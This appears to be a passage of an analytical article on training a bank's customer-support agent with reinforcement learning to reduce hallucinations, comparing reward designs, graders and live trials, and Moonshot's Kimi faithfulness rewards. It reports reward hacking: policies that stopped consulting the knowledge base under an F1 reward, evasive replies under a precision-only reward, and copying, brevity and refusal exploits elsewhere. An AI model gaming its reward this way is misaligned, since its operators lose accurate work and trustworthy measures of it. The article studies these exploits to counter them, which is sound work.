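The main offline test used 500 conversations that the bank's old bot had failed to finish. A GPT-5.5 grader flagged a text answer if it asserted something unsupported, distorted the evidence or broke one of the bank's rules for replies. The hallucination rate in the table therefore covers more than unsupported claims. "Intent match" is the share of all outcomes, including transfers and questions, that a second grader judged to address the customer's need.

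| Training | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Supervised, on GPT-5.5's examples | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| F1, all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% |
| F1, verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| The same, with retrieval bonus | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
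| The same, with rulebook penalty | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| New formula in place of F1 | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Ten weighted checks in place of the rulebook penalty | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| The same, with length penalties (final) | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding precision alone produced evasive replies, as Meta's experiments would suggest, and lowered intent match by 27 points. Rewarding coverage alone made the policy hallucinate more than it had before training, because the reward did not penalise invented additions. Dropping the unverified claims from the checklist helped but also lowered intent match, presumably because customers needed some of those claims.

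The retrieval bonus was a response to an exploit in which policies under F1 had nearly stopped opening the knowledge base and answered from memorised patterns. The bonus reduced hallucinations by about six points, though the policy also answered fewer customers in text.

The rulebook penalty covers replies that are fully supported but break the rules, which no support term can detect. For example, the agent's tools may show how much the inviter will receive, but the agent must not tell the invited friend. In this version, a grader scored compliance, g, from 0 to 1, and the program multiplied the reward by 0.4 + 0.6g. The test counts both rule-breaking and unsupported claims, so part of the resulting fall from 26.7 to 17.2 per cent must come from less rule-breaking rather than better grounding.

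The ten checks that replaced this penalty were based on comments from support-quality assessors, who read 674 of the agent's answers and described what was wrong with them. For instance, the agent had mixed up the inviter and the friend, left out when a bonus would be paid, or ignored a customer's frustration. The researchers turned recurring complaints into 14 yes-or-no checks and kept those that a policy failed in more than 5 per cent of conversations and clearly more often than human operators did. Failing a check with the top weight of 0.5 reduces an answer's reward by 30 per cent, and failing one with a weight of 0.1 reduces it by 6 per cent.

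This was the only late change that improved all three measures, and it raised intent match by ten points. But it also added a penalty for missing the customer's need, so it is unknown how much each check contributed.

The length penalties made almost no difference to the scores. They halve the reward if the output is malformed or a single step exceeds 5,000 tokens, and reduce it further if the whole attempt exceeds that length.

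### Fewer inventions, about as many distortions

The final GRPO policy had a lower hallucination rate than the supervised policy, 8.6 against 13.6 per cent, but also a lower intent match, 71.5 against 80.4 per cent. It answered in text in 88.9 per cent of conversations, while the supervised policy left the referral topic in 22.9 per cent and transferred another 11.0 per cent. Per 100 conversations, each policy gave about 8 flagged answers, but the GRPO policy gave 81 unflagged answers and the supervised policy only 52. So the support term didn't lower the hallucination rate by making the policy say less. Intent match may have dropped because the GRPO policy sometimes answered when it should have asked a question or transferred the customer to a person, though *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* doesn't break the figure down.

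Claims from outside the retrieved evidence appeared in 6.0 per cent of the supervised policy's answers and 0.8 per cent of the GRPO policy's, while distortions of the evidence fell only from 10.2 to 8.0 per cent. In the researchers' example of a distortion, the agent reads that a status updates within 96 hours and tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours. Better search wouldn't fix these distortions. When the researchers replaced the agent's search results with the correct knowledge-base text, the hallucination rate on the 207 conversations that needed it went from 8.3 to 8.2 per cent.

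Some of the gain depends on the policy reasoning before it answers. With reasoning switched off, the same weights had a hallucination rate of 15.3 per cent, higher than the supervised policy's rate in the main test, and intent match fell to 58.3.

GPT-5.5 wrote the supervised examples, supplied the training scores and graded the test, an overlap the previous section warns about. The researchers therefore had three other models grade the same answers. GPT-5.2 gave hallucination rates about one percentage point higher than GPT-5.5's for both policies. The two graders from other companies gave much lower rates. Kimi K3 flagged 4.5 per cent of the supervised policy's answers and 1.5 per cent of the GRPO policy's, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged only slightly more. All four graders gave the GRPO policy a lower rate than the supervised policy, but the rates vary so much between graders that the 8.6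 per cent figure means little unless the grader is named.

The grader's judgements also differed from those of human reviewers. On 1,025 held-out answers, the grader caught 74 per cent of those in which at least one reviewer had marked an error, and 83 per cent of its flags matched a reviewer's mark. The team checked the 291 disagreements by hand. In 103, the grader had missed a substantive error. In 70, the annotation software had misled the reviewers by garbling currency symbols, and in 40, the grader had correctly flagged missing information that the reviewers overlooked.

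Repeated tuning against one set of 500 conversations could also have inflated the final version's results. On 500 new conversations from two weeks later, its hallucination rate was 7.1 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for the supervised policy. The gap in intent match was much the same as before.

### Five agents on live traffic

T-Tech then ran a nine-day trial that randomly assigned each of 19,118 customers to one of five agents. Assessors reviewed 800 conversations from each trained policy without knowing which agent had produced them.

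| Agent | Closed without an operator | Operator time per customer | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | – |
| Supervised policy | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| GRPO, style reward | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| GRPO, final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

In the same review, the assessors found unsupported factual claims in 5.0 per cent of the supervised policy's answers and 0.6 per cent of the final GRPO policy's. This is the paper's best evidence that the support term worked, because people judged answers to real traffic and their results are close to the offline grader's figures of 6.0 and 0.8 per cent for claims from outside the evidence. An error counted only when three of five assessors chose the same category, so the true rates may be somewhat higher for both policies.

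The style policy shows the risk of choosing a reward by its offline scores. Its reward replaced coverage with a mixture of two ratings, one for how closely the answer followed a template of a good operator's reply and one for how well it met the customer's need. The templates left out names, dates and amounts so that the grader would judge only structure, level of detail and tone. In a direct comparison on these qualities, the style policy beat the final one in 74.2 per cent of the votes that weren't ties. The grader used for that comparison agreed reasonably well with human labels on 1,500 pairs of answers. Yet the style policy closed fewer conversations than the other trained policies and saved less than half as much operator time.

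In this trial, a calibrated measure of how answers read was a poor guide to whether they worked. Intent match was no better: the supervised policy scored highest on it and the final policy lowest of the three, yet the final policy closed the most conversations. The trial doesn't show that a good style puts customers off, because the style policy also lacked the precision-first formula and the ten checks, and its offline hallucination rate was 23.5 per cent. It may have lost for those reasons.

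### The comparison with the old bot

An eight-day A/B test then compared the final policy with the old bot, with about 17,500 conversations on each side. The share of conversations closed without an operator rose from 63.3 to 80.8 per cent, and operator time per customer fell by 30.4 per cent.

A conversation may close because the customer gave up, not because the problem was solved. The rate of repeat contacts within 48 hours, which is a partial check on this, fell from 34.1 to 28.9 per cent. Assessors found at least one error in 9.3 per cent of the new agent's interactions and 25.9 per cent of the old bot's. Advice unrelated to the customer's needs rose from 4.4 to 6.6 per cent. One would expect a rise if the policy padded its answers with safe facts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Average satisfaction was slightly lower with the new agent, at 4.38 against 4.45, which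 could also be due to chance.

The A/B test compares two complete systems. The old bot was a tree of hand-written rules that sorted customers into 20 scenarios and often returned a prewritten reply. The new agent has a different knowledge base, different tools and a language model that controls them, so we can't tell from the test how much of the 17.5-point gain came from each of these and how much from the training. The researchers could put an upper limit of two points on the effect of one new tool, a search for missing applications, because the agent used it in only 2.0 per cent of conversations.

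The five-agent trial shows more clearly what the training contributed. The supervised policy raised the share of closed conversations by 18.9 points over the old bot, the policy trained with the final reward raised it by 21.1, and GPT-5.5, with no special training, raised it by 21.9. Most of the gain in automation therefore came from replacing the tree with a capable agent. The final reward contributed more to accuracy, with unsupported claims falling by nearly nine-tenths relative to the supervised policy. No two live arms differed only in the support term, so its share of this drop can't be isolated. The two policies learned from different material, and the final reward had several other parts.

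The trial also provides little evidence about other settings, because it covers one programme at one company in one language, and an agent that can only look things up. In the first weeks after deployment, the agent closed between 84 and 88 per cent of conversations. Assessors recorded errors in 12.1 per cent of 13,615 consultations, and average satisfaction was about 4.1, both worse than in the A/B test. The agent didn't necessarily get worse, since the mix of customers may have changed, but these results are a reason not to treat eight days of testing as conclusive.

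### What Moonshot has disclosed

T-Tech's policy has one narrow job, but Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, has disclosed a faithfulness reward for a general-purpose model, Kimi K2. For this model, released in July 2025, Moonshot trained a grader to find sentences that make a factual claim without supporting evidence in the context, an idea it took from the FACTS Grounding benchmark. It then used the grader as a reward model. Moonshot said it did this because an agent has to stay faithful across many rounds of tool use and through its own chains of reasoning.

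Kimi K2 did well on tests of faithfulness. Moonshot reported a score of 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, against about 68 for two other open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. As measured by HHEM, 1.1 per cent of Kimi K2's summaries contained hallucinations, against 11.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 5.5 per cent for Qwen3-235B. The models differ in nearly everything, so we can't tell from the scores what the grader contributed. The description of the grader also omits its weight, its error rate and any comparison with training without it.

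Moonshot's next report, *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), describes graders that score chat, coding and search agents, in addition to rewards that a program can check. The listed criteria include helpfulness, relevance, the right level of detail, how finished work looks and following instructions, but not support by a source. The list gives examples and may be incomplete, so Moonshot may still have used the older grader. K2.5 didn't directly inherit the effect of the K2 reward, because its training started from K2's base model, which had not been through reinforcement learning, though some of its fine-tuning examples came from the finished K2. To limit reward hacking, Moonshot varied the graders' checklists by task.

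*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model released that July. Its abstract mentions reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks, but no particular reward.

Ant Group named the exploits that its faithfulness reward had produced in its insurance model, but Moonshot's description of the K2 grader doesn't mention copying, brevity or refusal. K2 may never have learned these behaviours, or Moonshot may have dealt with them without reporting it.
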